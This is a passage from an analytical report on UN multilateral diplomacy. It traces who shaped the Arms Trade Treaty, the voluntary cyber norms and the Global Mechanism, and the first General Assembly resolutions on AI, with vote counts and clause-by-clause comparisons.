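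Campaigners wanted the next round to allow a vote. Oxfam's *Finishing the job* warned that another conference under the consensus rule might fail again or produce a very weak text. According to the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2012), the same seven states drafted the resolution that set up a final conference for March 2013. They kept the consensus rule, but the adopted resolution also asked the conference president to report to the Assembly as soon as possible after the last day, and kept the subject open there.

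Woolcott calls that seemingly routine sentence an "off-ramp" because it let delegations legitimately take the text to the Assembly if the conference failed. The United States had its consensus rule, but the sponsors could get around any state that abused it.

### Blocked on Thursday, adopted on Tuesday

The final conference opened on 18 March 2013 and had nine working days. Woolcott appointed 11 facilitators to hold informal talks on separate parts of the treaty and issued three drafts, each of which he considered stronger than the last. On the morning of Thursday 28 March, he knew that one state intended to block the treaty, and two more joined it during the day. He explained in the United Nations' *Press Conference by President of Arms Trade Treaty Conference* that Syria had first objected before he put the text to the conference, so he kept negotiating. When that failed, he put the text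 to the conference and ruled that the objections of Iran, North Korea and Syria meant there was no consensus. All three said that the treaty was unbalanced and would work against them.

The following Tuesday, 2 April, Costa Rica introduced the same text in the General Assembly for itself and 64 other states, and 44 more joined as co-sponsors. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2013) reports 154 votes in favour, 3 against and 23 abstentions, and says Angola and Cape Verde later stated that they had meant to vote yes. The United States voted in favour, while China, India and Russia abstained.

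Reporters asked Woolcott what difference the lack of consensus would make. "Not much", he said. Consensus would have made the treaty look more legitimate, he said, but the text was the same. He called the consensus rule "a real problem" for the UN.

Once the sponsors had gone to a vote, they were free to drop their concessions, but they dropped none. Changing the text would have invited every delegation to seek its own changes, and would probably have lost them American support. So the vote defeated three isolated governments, but the treaty kept everything the large exporters and importers had obtained under the consensus rule in the previous weeks.

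Taking the treaty to a vote also worked because so few states objected. If the United States had blocked consensus in March 2013, the sponsors could still have called a vote, but they would have lost the US support they had accepted the consensus rule to get.

### Who won each clause

The treaty requires exporting governments to screen arms sales in two steps. Article 6 bans a transfer if it would break a UN arms embargo or another international obligation, or if the government knows that buyers would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not ban the transfer, Article 7 requires officials to assess whether the export would help or harm peace and security, and whether someone could use the weapons for terrorism, organised crime or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. They must also consider ways to reduce these risks,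 and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

Ammunition was one of the main disputes. The July 2012 draft left it off the list of covered weapons, although most delegations insisted on including it, according to Reaching Critical Will (2012), a disarmament group that follows UN negotiations. Exporters still had to control ammunition and apply the main bans and the risk test to it, but they did not have to apply one further paragraph of criteria. Ammunition sales to countries outside the treaty might have escaped the risk test altogether because of the wording of another article. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, still considered the overall scope broad.

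In the adopted treaty, ammunition has its own Article 3, and exporters must apply both Article 6 and Article 7 before they approve a sale. That closed the gap for outside buyers. But the treaty does not require governments to record or report the ammunition exports they approve, or require the countries that ammunition passes through to regulate its transit. The Small Arms Survey study attributes these omissions to opposition from Russia, the United States and others. Most delegations had wanted the treaty to treat ammunition like guns, but it does so only for the export decision.

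The American delegation won more clearly on the risk test. The word "overriding" first appeared in the July 2012 draft, and Small Arms Survey found that the vast majority of states that spoke about it wanted "substantial" instead. Comparable agreements mostly use a test of "clear" risk or "likely" misuse. The United States strongly supported "overriding", which stayed in the text, because it wanted the treaty to recognise that some arms transfers make a region safer.

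The meaning of "overriding" risk in the treaty is still open. If officials put the chance that a buyer's army will use a shipment of rifles in serious abuses at 30 per cent, New Zealand would probably refuse the sale, because it told the Assembly that it would read "overriding" as "substantial". Switzerland circulated a model declaration under which an exporter refuses if the harm is more likely than not, so an exporter using it could approve the same sale. The American view appears to be that officials should weigh the harm against the benefits to peace and security, so they might approve even at 60 per cent if they rated the benefits highly enough. The first Russian version of the treaty had "significant risk" and the first Spanish one "clear risk", and the UN later corrected both.

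The same Small Arms Survey study traces several smaller clauses to particular governments or lobbies:

| Clause | What the adopted text provides | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Brokering | States regulate brokers "pursuant to" their own national laws | Canada, which resisted a firm duty to regulate |
| Gifts and loans of weapons | No mention, though earlier drafts named them | China, which opposed the wording |
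| Existing defence agreements | Parties may not cite the treaty as grounds for voiding them | India, a major importer worried about its supplies |
| Gender-based violence | Exporters must take the risk into account, but need not refuse on that ground alone | Campaigners and their allies, against several states |

Supporters of a strong treaty had some successes in its less prominent provisions. The 2012 draft would have let states honour other agreements that conflicted with the treaty, but the adopted text requires such agreements to be consistent with it. Parties can amend the treaty by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails, so no single member can block an amendment the way Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in March 2013. Woolcott also lowered the number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect from 65 to 50, and it took effect on 24 December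 2014.

On small arms, the American prediction of 2006 was partly right. The treaty requires parties to keep export records for at least ten years, but all UN members had already made a non-binding promise in 2005 to keep records of small arms transfers for at least 20. The treaty's brokering clause is also weaker than the one in the Programme of Action. The 2014 study concludes that the treaty adds most for larger weapons such as tanks and aircraft, which had fewer rules before. The American delegation had asked for some of the wording that kept the standard low.

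### Who has joined, and what has changed

By 24 August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States is one of those 25, and told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. China, which abstained in 2013, is now a party, but Russia and India are not.

Membership is very uneven by region. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026), a presentation by the head of the treaty's secretariat, puts it at 93 per cent of states in Europe, 81 per cent in the Americas, 57 per cent in Africa, 47 per cent in Oceania and 23 per cent in Asia. Ecuador was the latest to join, in May 2026. Solmirano also counts 33 of the world's 50 largest arms exporters among the parties, but that count overstates the treaty's reach because exporters differ so much in size. Impakter's *UN Arms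 Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* reports that eight of the top 25 exporters in 2020 were outside the treaty and made 62 per cent of recorded exports.

Kenya, one of the seven authors, sent only observers to the August 2026 conference and has never signed. It is much easier for a country to put its name on a draft resolution than to change its laws.

Research on the treaty covers laws better than shipments. Vestner, in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, examined how member states put Articles 6 and 7 into their laws, policies and practice, but chose not to examine which sales they approved. He found that members generally had the Article 6 bans in place, but carried out the risk assessment required by Article 7 in many different ways, especially when judging the effect of a sale on peace and security.

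There is little evidence that the treaty has changed who gets weapons. A good study would compare what members and non-members sold to the same abusive buyers before and after 2014. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the governments most eager to join tended to be those that already screened their exports, as European Union members had promised to do since 1998. One commentary, reposted by the Indian news site Udayavani, argues that exports still follow demand unless a sale would do serious political damage, but it offers no figures. Members also do not always submit their reports, and at the August 2026 conference they called on one another to submit overdue ones "without exception".

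Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wood and Abdul-Rahim (2015), in *The Birth and the Heart of the Arms Trade Treaty*, call the treaty a paradigm shift because states had never before written human rights standards into global law on arms transfers. Stavrianakis (2018), in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, describes critics who see it as an accommodation with global militarism. The two judgments are compatible, because states can write a new standard into law and still leave themselves room to keep selling arms much as before.

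### Sponsors, campaigners or exporters

Campaigners have the best claim to the idea of the treaty. They had a draft text three years before Straw's speech, and they pushed hard for the clause on gender-based violence, for which members were still adopting guidance in August 2026. They also influenced the text through the sponsors, which makes their influence hard to separate from the sponsors' own. According to Civil Service Quarterly, the British negotiating team built its position with one focus group of NGOs (Amnesty International, Oxfam and Saferworld) and another of arms companies and trade associations. But campaigners failed to get full coverage of ammunition, a "substantial" risk threshold or a conference that could decide by vote.

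The exporters decided much of the treaty's wording, and the United States did so without ever joining. The sponsors made concessions to win US membership and did not get it. They could have negotiated without the United States, as governments did in 1997 when they agreed a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN. The Arms Control Association had listed talks among like-minded states as an option in 2006. Such talks might have produced a stronger treaty with fewer exporters in it. China's membership is some evidence that the concessions worked, though China joined only in 2020, after Washington had rejected the treaty, and may have welcomed the contrast with the United States.

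The sponsors, more than the campaigners or exporters, kept the process alive through American votes against it in 2006 and 2008, a working group that recommended nothing and a failed conference in 2012. They returned to the Assembly each time with a slightly larger request, their diplomats chaired the talks, and the 2012 resolution gave them a way around the consensus rule. They were also lucky that a change of government in Washington made the 2009 bargain possible. Without that change they might still have had a treaty, but probably a later one with the United States voting against it.

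Some of the seven still work on the treaty. In January 2026 the British foreign ministry co-hosted a meeting on the treaty's first five-year strategy, as Wilton Park's *Advancing the ATT* (2026) records. Argentina's ambassador co-chairs the working group that recruits new members, according to the ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12* (2026).

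## Cyber norms, 1998 to 2026: closed expert groups write the rules and the excluded states demand a seat

Russia began its campaign on cyber security by asking for a ban, whereas the seven states behind the Arms Trade Treaty began with a request that few governments could refuse. In September 1998 Russia's ambassador to the UN wrote to the Secretary-General about "information weapons", and over the next few years Russian diplomats pressed for a legal regime against them. The General Assembly adopted a much milder resolution in its 1998 session, without a vote, in which states only expressed concern that information technology could upset international stability.

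Tikk and Kerttunen (2018), who had both advised members of later UN talks on the subject, suggest in *Parabasis* that Russia had two motives. They think it wanted to hold back the United States, whose lead in military computing had been obvious in the 1991 Gulf War, and to keep control of information at home after its wars in Chechnya. Russia's definition of the threat covered both attacks on another country's computer systems and the "mass manipulation" of a population to destabilise society. Other governments could read the proposal as arms control or as censorship.

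The United States replied that general principles would be premature, and the United Kingdom said that the law of armed conflict already covered the problem. Both saw a danger to the free flow of information. Sweden, speaking for the European Union, said that the First Committee should not be the main forum. Belarus, Brazil and Mexico were more sympathetic to Russia. Russia got no treaty, but it won the argument about the forum, and disarmament diplomats in the First Committee have handled the subject ever since. Russia used a yearly resolution to keep it there. The resolution had 14 sponsors in 2006, the first year other states could sign on, and about 80 in 2016.

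### Six groups of experts

In 2004 the subject went to a closed expert group that worked by consensus, and five more such groups followed. The Secretary-General appointed the members. The five permanent members of the Security Council always had seats, and the other ten seats, later 15, were allocated for regional balance, according to *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute. The members were experts only in a loose sense, since many held senior policy posts at home.

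| Years | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | No report |
| 2009–10 | 15 | Called for talks on norms |
| 2012–13 | 15 | Agreed that international law applies to cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Recommended 11 voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Explained how to apply the 11 norms |

The chair of the 2004–05 group said that its members "spoke different languages" even with interpreters. They had no agreed definitions and read international law differently. By 2009 cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia had made the subject more pressing. Healey and Maurer (2016), in *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict*, write that Washington largely ignored the Russian resolution for a decade, then began promoting its own norms under President Obama. In 2010, the year of the first expert report, the United States co-sponsored Russia's resolution.

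In the 2012–13 group, Russia conceded to the American and British view that existing international law was enough and that states did not need a new treaty. The experts added that further norms could follow, which left work for the next group.

China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sat on all of the first five groups. Tikk and Kerttunen's membership table shows 38 states with a seat on at least one of these groups, which leaves 155 UN members that had none.

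### The eleven norms

The 20 experts appointed in 2014 met for four separate weeks under a Brazilian chair and finished on 26 June 2015. Their norms are voluntary and meant for peacetime. Three of them tell states what to avoid. A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyberattacks, damage critical infrastructure such as power grids, or harm another country's computer emergency response teams (the specialists who deal with attacks as they happen). The other eight ask states to do things:

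- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable
- weigh all the evidence after an incident
- help one another against terrorists and criminals
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help
- keep supply chains secure and stop malicious tools from spreading
- encourage people to report software flaws

Michele Markoff, the State Department official who worked on these talks, described how the list came about in *An Overview of the Identification of Norms in the GGE* (2016). Chinese and Russian colleagues had remarked that most state activity in cyberspace happens in peacetime, which made her wonder what additional norms might help. The United States had long championed three of the resulting norms, those on critical infrastructure, response teams and requests for help. Other states, which she did not name, had championed the norm against spreading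 malicious tools.

In January 2015, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, an informal coalition drawn from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, sent the UN a rival code of conduct. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), the experts "noted" it in one sentence. Russia had more success on a single point. According to Grigsby (2015) in *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Russia got the group to add at the last minute that governments should substantiate public accusations of state-sponsored attacks.

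In a speech in Seoul on 18 May 2015, John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that no country should intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure online, or support anyone who did. The experts kept most of this norm in their report but made an important change, limiting it to activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law".

That condition weakens the norm considerably. Suppose a government switches off part of a rival's power grid for an hour during a crisis, then argues that the outage was legal because it was too brief to count as a use of force. The outage would plainly violate the norm as Kerry worded it, but under the adopted wording, critics must first show that it was illegal, in which case it already broke a binding rule. The experts negotiated in private, and their report does not record who wanted the condition. It suited any government with a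 strong cyber force, including the American one.

Grigsby objected instead that there was no agreed definition of critical infrastructure. The United States listed 16 sectors and Germany nine. The American list included film studios, so by that definition North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure.

The norm on requests for help also became narrower. Kerry had wanted every country to curb malicious activity from its territory and do what it could for the victims. The experts asked states to respond only to "appropriate" requests, and only when critical infrastructure was under attack. A government asked to stop an attack from its territory may also take its sovereignty into account, and a refusal could count as a response. Grigsby still thought this was one of the more useful parts of the report, because national response teams sometimes waited days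 for an answer from their counterparts abroad, and many contacts in an older G8 network did not answer the phone.

The United States has a good claim to have steered both norms, since it championed the ideas and was a member of the group. Kerry's speech is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the group had already met for three of its four weeks when he gave it, and he may have been announcing wording that was close to agreed. The accounts that credit the United States also come mostly from Americans.

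The list omits Kerry's proposal that governments stop stealing trade secrets to help their own companies. Obama got that promise from China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in September 2015. The British prime minister got a similar one in October, and the G20 leaders adopted it in November. The United States had a stronger position at a summit that Xi wanted to go well than in a group where any of 20 members could object.

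Healey and Maurer give several reasons why 2015 went so well, including rising alarm about attacks and the personal interest of Obama and Xi. The least flattering is that promising to follow a norm is easy. On 23 December the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that welcomed the report by experts from 20 governments and called on all 193 member states to be guided by it.

### 2017 and 2018: one group fails and two replace it

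The 25 experts appointed in 2016 had to say how international law applies to cyber operations but could not agree. In a statement afterwards, quoted by China-US Focus, Markoff complained that some participants seemed to think states could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions". Opponents of spelling out the rules of war for cyberspace argued that doing so would make war there look acceptable. According to Grigsby, China had used this argument in the 2012–13 group to keep any mention of humanitarian law out of that group's report.

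The 25 experts' failure left the subject without a forum. In the autumn of 2018 the United States and Russia, as main sponsors, each tabled a draft resolution to create one. The United States proposed another expert group, while Russia proposed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join and that would also work by consensus. The First Committee approved both drafts on 8 November.

The plenary adopted Russia's text on 5 December as resolution 73/27, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018). The American text was delayed in the budget committee because of the cost of the experts' meetings, as Digital Watch's *UNGA adopts Russian proposal on cybersecurity* reported at the time. It passed on 22 December as resolution 73/266, by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions.

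At least 64 states must have voted for both drafts, since the two received 257 yes votes in total and the UN has 193 members. Those governments apparently saw no need to choose between Washington and Moscow. A working group gave them a seat, and they lost nothing by also supporting another expert group.

Russia had sat on every expert group, so it had no complaint about being excluded. It probably expected more support for binding rules in a larger forum. Some governments did feel shut out. Cuba and Iran, which were not in the 2014–15 group, later told the working group that the process behind the 2015 norms had not been inclusive enough to reflect universal agreement.

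### What changed when everyone could join

The working group and the new expert group both reached consensus in 2021 without changing the list of norms. The experts wrote guidance on how to apply each one. A second working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, ran from 2021 to July 2025 with a mandate to develop the norms further and, if necessary, change them or write new ones.

| | Expert group, 2015 | Working group, 2021 | Working group, 2025 |
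|---|---|---|---|
| Open to | 20 states | All members | All members |
| Norms | 11 new ones | The same 11 | The same 11 |
| Further norms | Possible over time | Possible in future | Discussed, none agreed |
| Help with applying them | A remark that poorer countries may need time | States to survey their own efforts and share good practice | A draft checklist, still unfinished |
| Next forum | Another expert group | Second working group | A permanent body |

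Kastelic (2026) reviewed more than 800 interventions on norms at the second working group for *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a chapter in a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He found that states spent much of the group's four years arguing over whether to apply the existing norms or write new ones. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the European Union wanted to concentrate on applying them. Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia wanted new norms or a treaty. Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and South Africa said the group could do both, and everyone accepted this in its 2022 progress report, but the disagreement continued.

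Governments proposed new norms on several subjects, including artificial intelligence, which Algeria, Bangladesh and South Africa raised. None got consensus. In 2023 states asked Gafoor to write a checklist, a more modest step, but Cuba and Iran opposed it, and Egypt, Russia and the United States had reservations. In July 2025 the group took note of his draft and agreed to keep working on it. The final report also omitted the group's debates on human rights and on how to establish who is behind an attack.

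The wider membership changed who spoke. Kastelic's chart shows 35 individual states that spoke on norms at least ten times. Ten of them, including Costa Rica, El Salvador, Fiji, Iran, Mauritius and Singapore, had no seat on any of the first five expert groups. The other 25 had held one, so the wider membership mostly gave a bigger platform to governments that had already taken part.

The newcomers brought different concerns. Fiji and Mauritius pointed out that developing countries might need help even to work out which of their infrastructure was critical. Other delegations wanted more attention to hospitals, civil aviation and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Some of this led to practical results, including a global directory of contact points, which the working group recommended and which now exists. Several states saw the directory as a way to make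 the norms work. It gives a country under attack someone to call, which supports the 2015 norm on requests for help more than a new paragraph would have.

The list may have stayed unchanged because most governments were content with it. Kastelic found no state on record as opposing the 11 norms outright, and most of those who spoke on the subject in 2023 thought them sufficient. The consensus rule may also have kept the list as it was. Once the Assembly had accepted it, any state could block a change, so the existing norms were hard to remove. The 20 governments that wrote the list in 2015 gained more by going first than the other 173 did by joining later.

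### A programme of action becomes a Global Mechanism

In 2020 France and Egypt, with several dozen other governments, proposed to replace the two parallel tracks with a single permanent one. They called it a programme of action, the same name as the small arms plan of 2001, and wanted it to help states apply existing norms. The Assembly welcomed the idea by a large majority in 2022. Russia voted against it and preferred a permanent version of the working group, with binding rules still on its agenda.

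The compromise took until 11 July 2025, when the working group adopted its final report by consensus. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, notes that the report gave the UN its first permanent forum on the subject. The forum's official title is usually shortened to the Global Mechanism.

The French and Egyptian group got a permanent mechanism focused on practical work. It holds a plenary every year, faces a review every five years and has two thematic groups, one of them on helping countries that lack skills and equipment. Russia kept the consensus rule and the possibility of new norms. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) called the agreement a major achievement but raised concerns about the drawbacks of consensus. In April 2026 Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights online, warned that a strict reading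 of the consensus rule could slow the new body and dilute its ambitions.

Members have spent most of the mechanism's first year on procedure. At the opening session in March 2026, they elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair, although Russia complained about the silence procedure that preceded the election. Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the draft agenda, and according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, the session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would run the thematic groups.

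López settled both questions by July, when the first substantive plenary met in New York. Members adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. López confirmed Australia and Egypt as co-facilitators of the thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on building skills. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) records that Nicaragua and Venezuela still wanted all members to elect co-facilitators or approve them by consensus.

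A new dispute about exclusion arose after some governments objected to the accreditation of several non-state organisations, which kept them out of the talks. Canada, Italy and Norway criticised this, while other governments replied that the agreed rules allowed such objections and that they kept politics out of the talks. Many speakers described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws faster and lets less skilled attackers do more. Some participants also called for the talks not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI governance. Russia again asked for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian association for information security.

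The thematic groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, and López sent out guiding questions for them in November. By then the mechanism had not agreed on any new norms, which is unsurprising because it had held only one substantive plenary.

### Whether states observe the norms

On 23 December 2015, the same day the Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement. If the charges are right, Russia broke the critical infrastructure norm it had helped write earlier that year.

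Russia is not the only government facing such accusations. In the 2021–25 working group, states on every side, including China, Poland, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as evidence that others ignored the norms. The accusers are interested parties. The norms were also written for peacetime, so wartime operations are an imperfect test of whether states follow them.

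Counting violations would not show whether the norms restrain governments. Researchers see attacks that succeed and become public, but they cannot see operations that a government considered and dropped because of a norm. Nor can they easily tell a norm's influence from fear of retaliation. They could test the norm on requests for help more easily, by asking national response teams how many requests they received and how quickly they answered, but such requests usually stay between the two governments.

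The evidence is better on whether states have adopted the norms on paper. States can fill in a voluntary UN survey of what they have done to apply the norms, and some, including Ghana and South Korea, said the survey had helped them make policy at home. Costa Rica, Kenya, Brazil and Sri Lanka described how they had worked the norms into their own laws or policies. Russia submitted a review finding that its legislation complied. The governments wrote these reports themselves, and the reports contain little about what their intelligence services do.

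Progress has been slow on the harder question of how international law applies to cyberspace, over which the 2016–17 group failed. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position on it. That is 19 per cent of the UN's membership, 13 years after the experts first agreed that international law did apply.

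### Did voluntary norms delay a treaty?

Russia told the working group that voluntary norms benefit only states with more advanced technology, and Cuba and Nicaragua agreed that such norms could not keep the peace. A state that can break into others' networks loses nothing by making a promise it is free to ignore, while weaker states get no legal protection. Tikk and Kerttunen make a similar case but trust Russia no more than the United States. They argue that neither power wanted binding commitments for itself and that repeated redrafting of voluntary norms left everyone else waiting.

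The other side says that a treaty was never available on acceptable terms. *Controlling cyber conflict*, published in The Strategist by an Australian policy institute, reports that Washington regards a broad treaty as unverifiable and deceptive. Inspectors cannot count cyber weapons the way they count missiles, because a government can copy software in seconds and it looks much like ordinary security tools. Canada, Estonia, Germany and Poland added that new rules would not help because states were already breaking the existing ones.

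The record of votes and co-sponsors supports this second view. In 2018, 119 states voted for Russia's open working group. When Russia later put forward a draft UN convention on information security, it had six co-sponsors: Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. China did not co-sponsor it. Many governments plainly wanted a seat in the talks but not Russia's treaty. The voluntary norms can hardly have delayed a text with so little support, and no such norms existed for the first 17 years after Russia's original proposal.

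Russia did get a treaty on a related subject. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a convention on cybercrime that had begun with a Russian-sponsored resolution in 2019. Binding UN rules on computers were therefore possible, but these cover criminals and how governments help one another catch them, and do not restrict what one government's hackers may do to another's power grid.

The critics have a stronger case when they make the narrower complaint that listing a duty as voluntary can weaken the claim that it is already law. The 2015 experts included due diligence, the duty not to let others launch attacks from one's territory, in their list of voluntary norms. Some governments, including Iran, the Netherlands and the members of the European Union, already regard that duty as binding law. Israel and Portugal treated it as voluntary in the working group, and the experts' list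 supports their position. A country under attack from a neighbour's servers could therefore be worse off than if there were no norm on the subject.

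## First AI resolutions, 2023 to 2026: rival sponsors set the vocabulary and military uses take a separate path

Governments in the UN cyber talks never agreed on a norm for artificial intelligence, but by 2024 the UN had adopted separate texts on the subject. The United States was the main sponsor of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was the main sponsor of 78/311, adopted on 1 July. Both governments kept military AI out of their drafts, so states that wanted to limit it had to work through other resolutions and separate talks in Geneva.

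### An American phrase becomes agreed language

The American resolution is titled *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development*. The White House had used "safe, secure and trustworthy" in July 2023 to describe voluntary promises by seven AI companies. President Biden put the same words in the title of an executive order on 30 October. On the same day, the G7 group of rich democracies used them in its principles for companies that develop advanced AI.

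American diplomats then spent about three months negotiating the UN text. Officials said they had held 42 hours of group talks and taken comments from 120 countries. They called some of the conversations heated, and said they had worked with China, Cuba and Russia as well as allies. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the draft.

The end of the title probably explains much of that support. Most UN members have no company that builds frontier AI, and many care more about access to the technology than about restraining it. The resolution ties AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health and other subjects. A Chinese news report on the adoption, 王 (2026), *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, emphasized the requirement that AI be human-centred.

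The United States brought less of its own policy to the UN than the shared phrase suggests. Under the executive order, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the US government and share the results of its safety tests. Computing power is only a rough proxy for ability, but this rule worked like a capability threshold, and the UN text has no equivalent. In that text, states encourage one another to test AI systems and reduce their risks before release, and to let users and outside researchers report flaws, misuse and incidents afterwards. These clauses are not binding, and they apply equally to a crop disease app and a frontier model.

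They are still useful to later sponsors, because a government that wants a UN text on testing or incident reporting can start from wording that all 193 members have accepted. The US phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also stayed in the UN's vocabulary after President Trump revoked Biden's order and its reporting duty in January 2025.

### China adds capacity-building

In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asked for a bigger say for developing countries and objected to exclusive groups. China's later UN resolution, *Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, focused on the part of the initiative that other governments would find hardest to oppose. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries get the skills, data and equipment they lack.

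Chinese diplomats negotiated the text in New York in the spring of 2024 and signed up more than 140 co-sponsors, slightly more than the Americans had. The United States joined the consensus, as China had on the American text, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, publicly thanked the Americans for their part in the talks.

| | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | In the title, with a definition | In the text, as agreed language |
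| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General references |
| Capacity | One aim among several | The main subject, including training, joint laboratories and technology transfer on agreed terms |
| Trade | No comparable clause | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Testing and incidents | Encouraged, for all AI systems | No comparable clause |
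| Scope | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |

The human rights clause in the American text is the strongest sentence in either resolution. China accepted it by co-sponsoring the draft, perhaps because each government decides for itself whether its systems comply. The trade clause gave China something in return. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Fu told reporters that China opposed American restrictions. But the trade clause does not mention chips or name any country, so the United States could accept it.

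Neither resolution mentions frontier models, loss of control or capability thresholds. Yet both sponsors, the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. In it, 28 countries and the European Union discussed frontier AI and warned of "unintended issues of control". The United States left this language out of its UN draft four months later, and China left it out of its own draft too.

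No public record explains the omission. A sponsor who wants 193 governments to agree has good reason to drop a subject that few of them have worked on, and many developing countries might have seen talk of dangerous models as an excuse to deny them the technology. The United States and China also had most of the leading AI companies, and may not have wanted the Assembly to examine what those companies were building. Because of the omission, anyone who wants frontier AI in a UN text still has to introduce the vocabulary as new wording and defend it.

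### The Global Digital Compact

The President of the General Assembly appointed co-facilitators, instead of a main sponsor, to draft the Global Digital Compact. Sweden's ambassador, Anna Karin Eneström, shared the job with a colleague from Rwanda and then, from late 2023, with Chola Milambo of Zambia. Eneström and Milambo published the zero draft on 1 April 2024 and revised it several times over the summer.

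The zero draft's AI section proposed a scientific panel on "AI and emerging technologies" and an annual dialogue on governing AI. In the final text, the panel covers only AI, and the dialogue takes place alongside existing UN meetings. Governments left the membership and rules of both to later talks, which produced resolution 79/325.

American wording also spread to the Compact. Resolution 78/265, which began as an American draft, listed 11 stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The Compact lists the same 11 stages in the same order, with "safe, secure and trustworthy" nearby. The American draft clearly shaped the text, but that does not mean the United States steered the negotiation, because Eneström and Milambo had good reason to copy a list that the whole Assembly had accepted in March.

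Russia objected on the day of adoption, 22 September 2024. Sergey Vershinin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the longer document to which the Compact was annexed. The amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it would not have changed the AI clauses.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, asked the Assembly to take no action on the amendment. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Russia distanced itself from the consensus. Supporters of the finished text had used a procedural motion to protect it, and African sponsorship of the motion helped because it made it hard for Russia to complain that Western governments had shut it out.

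### The count of 118 countries

Three days earlier, an advisory body of 39 experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres had published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The experts looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 of the 193 member states had joined none. Only seven countries had joined them all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

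The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the summit declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Including the G7 partly determined the result. Only G7 members can join a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have taken part in all seven initiatives.

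The figure of 118 is more reliable because it does not depend on the G7. Those 118 countries, 61 per cent of UN members, had no part in any of these efforts, and most were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The experts used the figure to argue for a UN panel and dialogue open to every country. Governments that prefer smaller groups can answer that these groups contain most of the countries whose companies build advanced models, and that a country with no such company loses little by not signing a declaration about those models. This answer is weaker for China, which had joined only the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, than for a small state with no AI industry. It also leaves out the people in the 118 countries who use the models or would be harmed by a serious accident.

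The count came too late to have much effect on the Compact. It is more useful as a measure of exclusion than as evidence that those left out would have written different rules.

### Russia's draft breaks the consensus

In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI governance to the Second Committee that supported the new panel and dialogue and affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI for non-military purposes. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), reports 42 abstentions.

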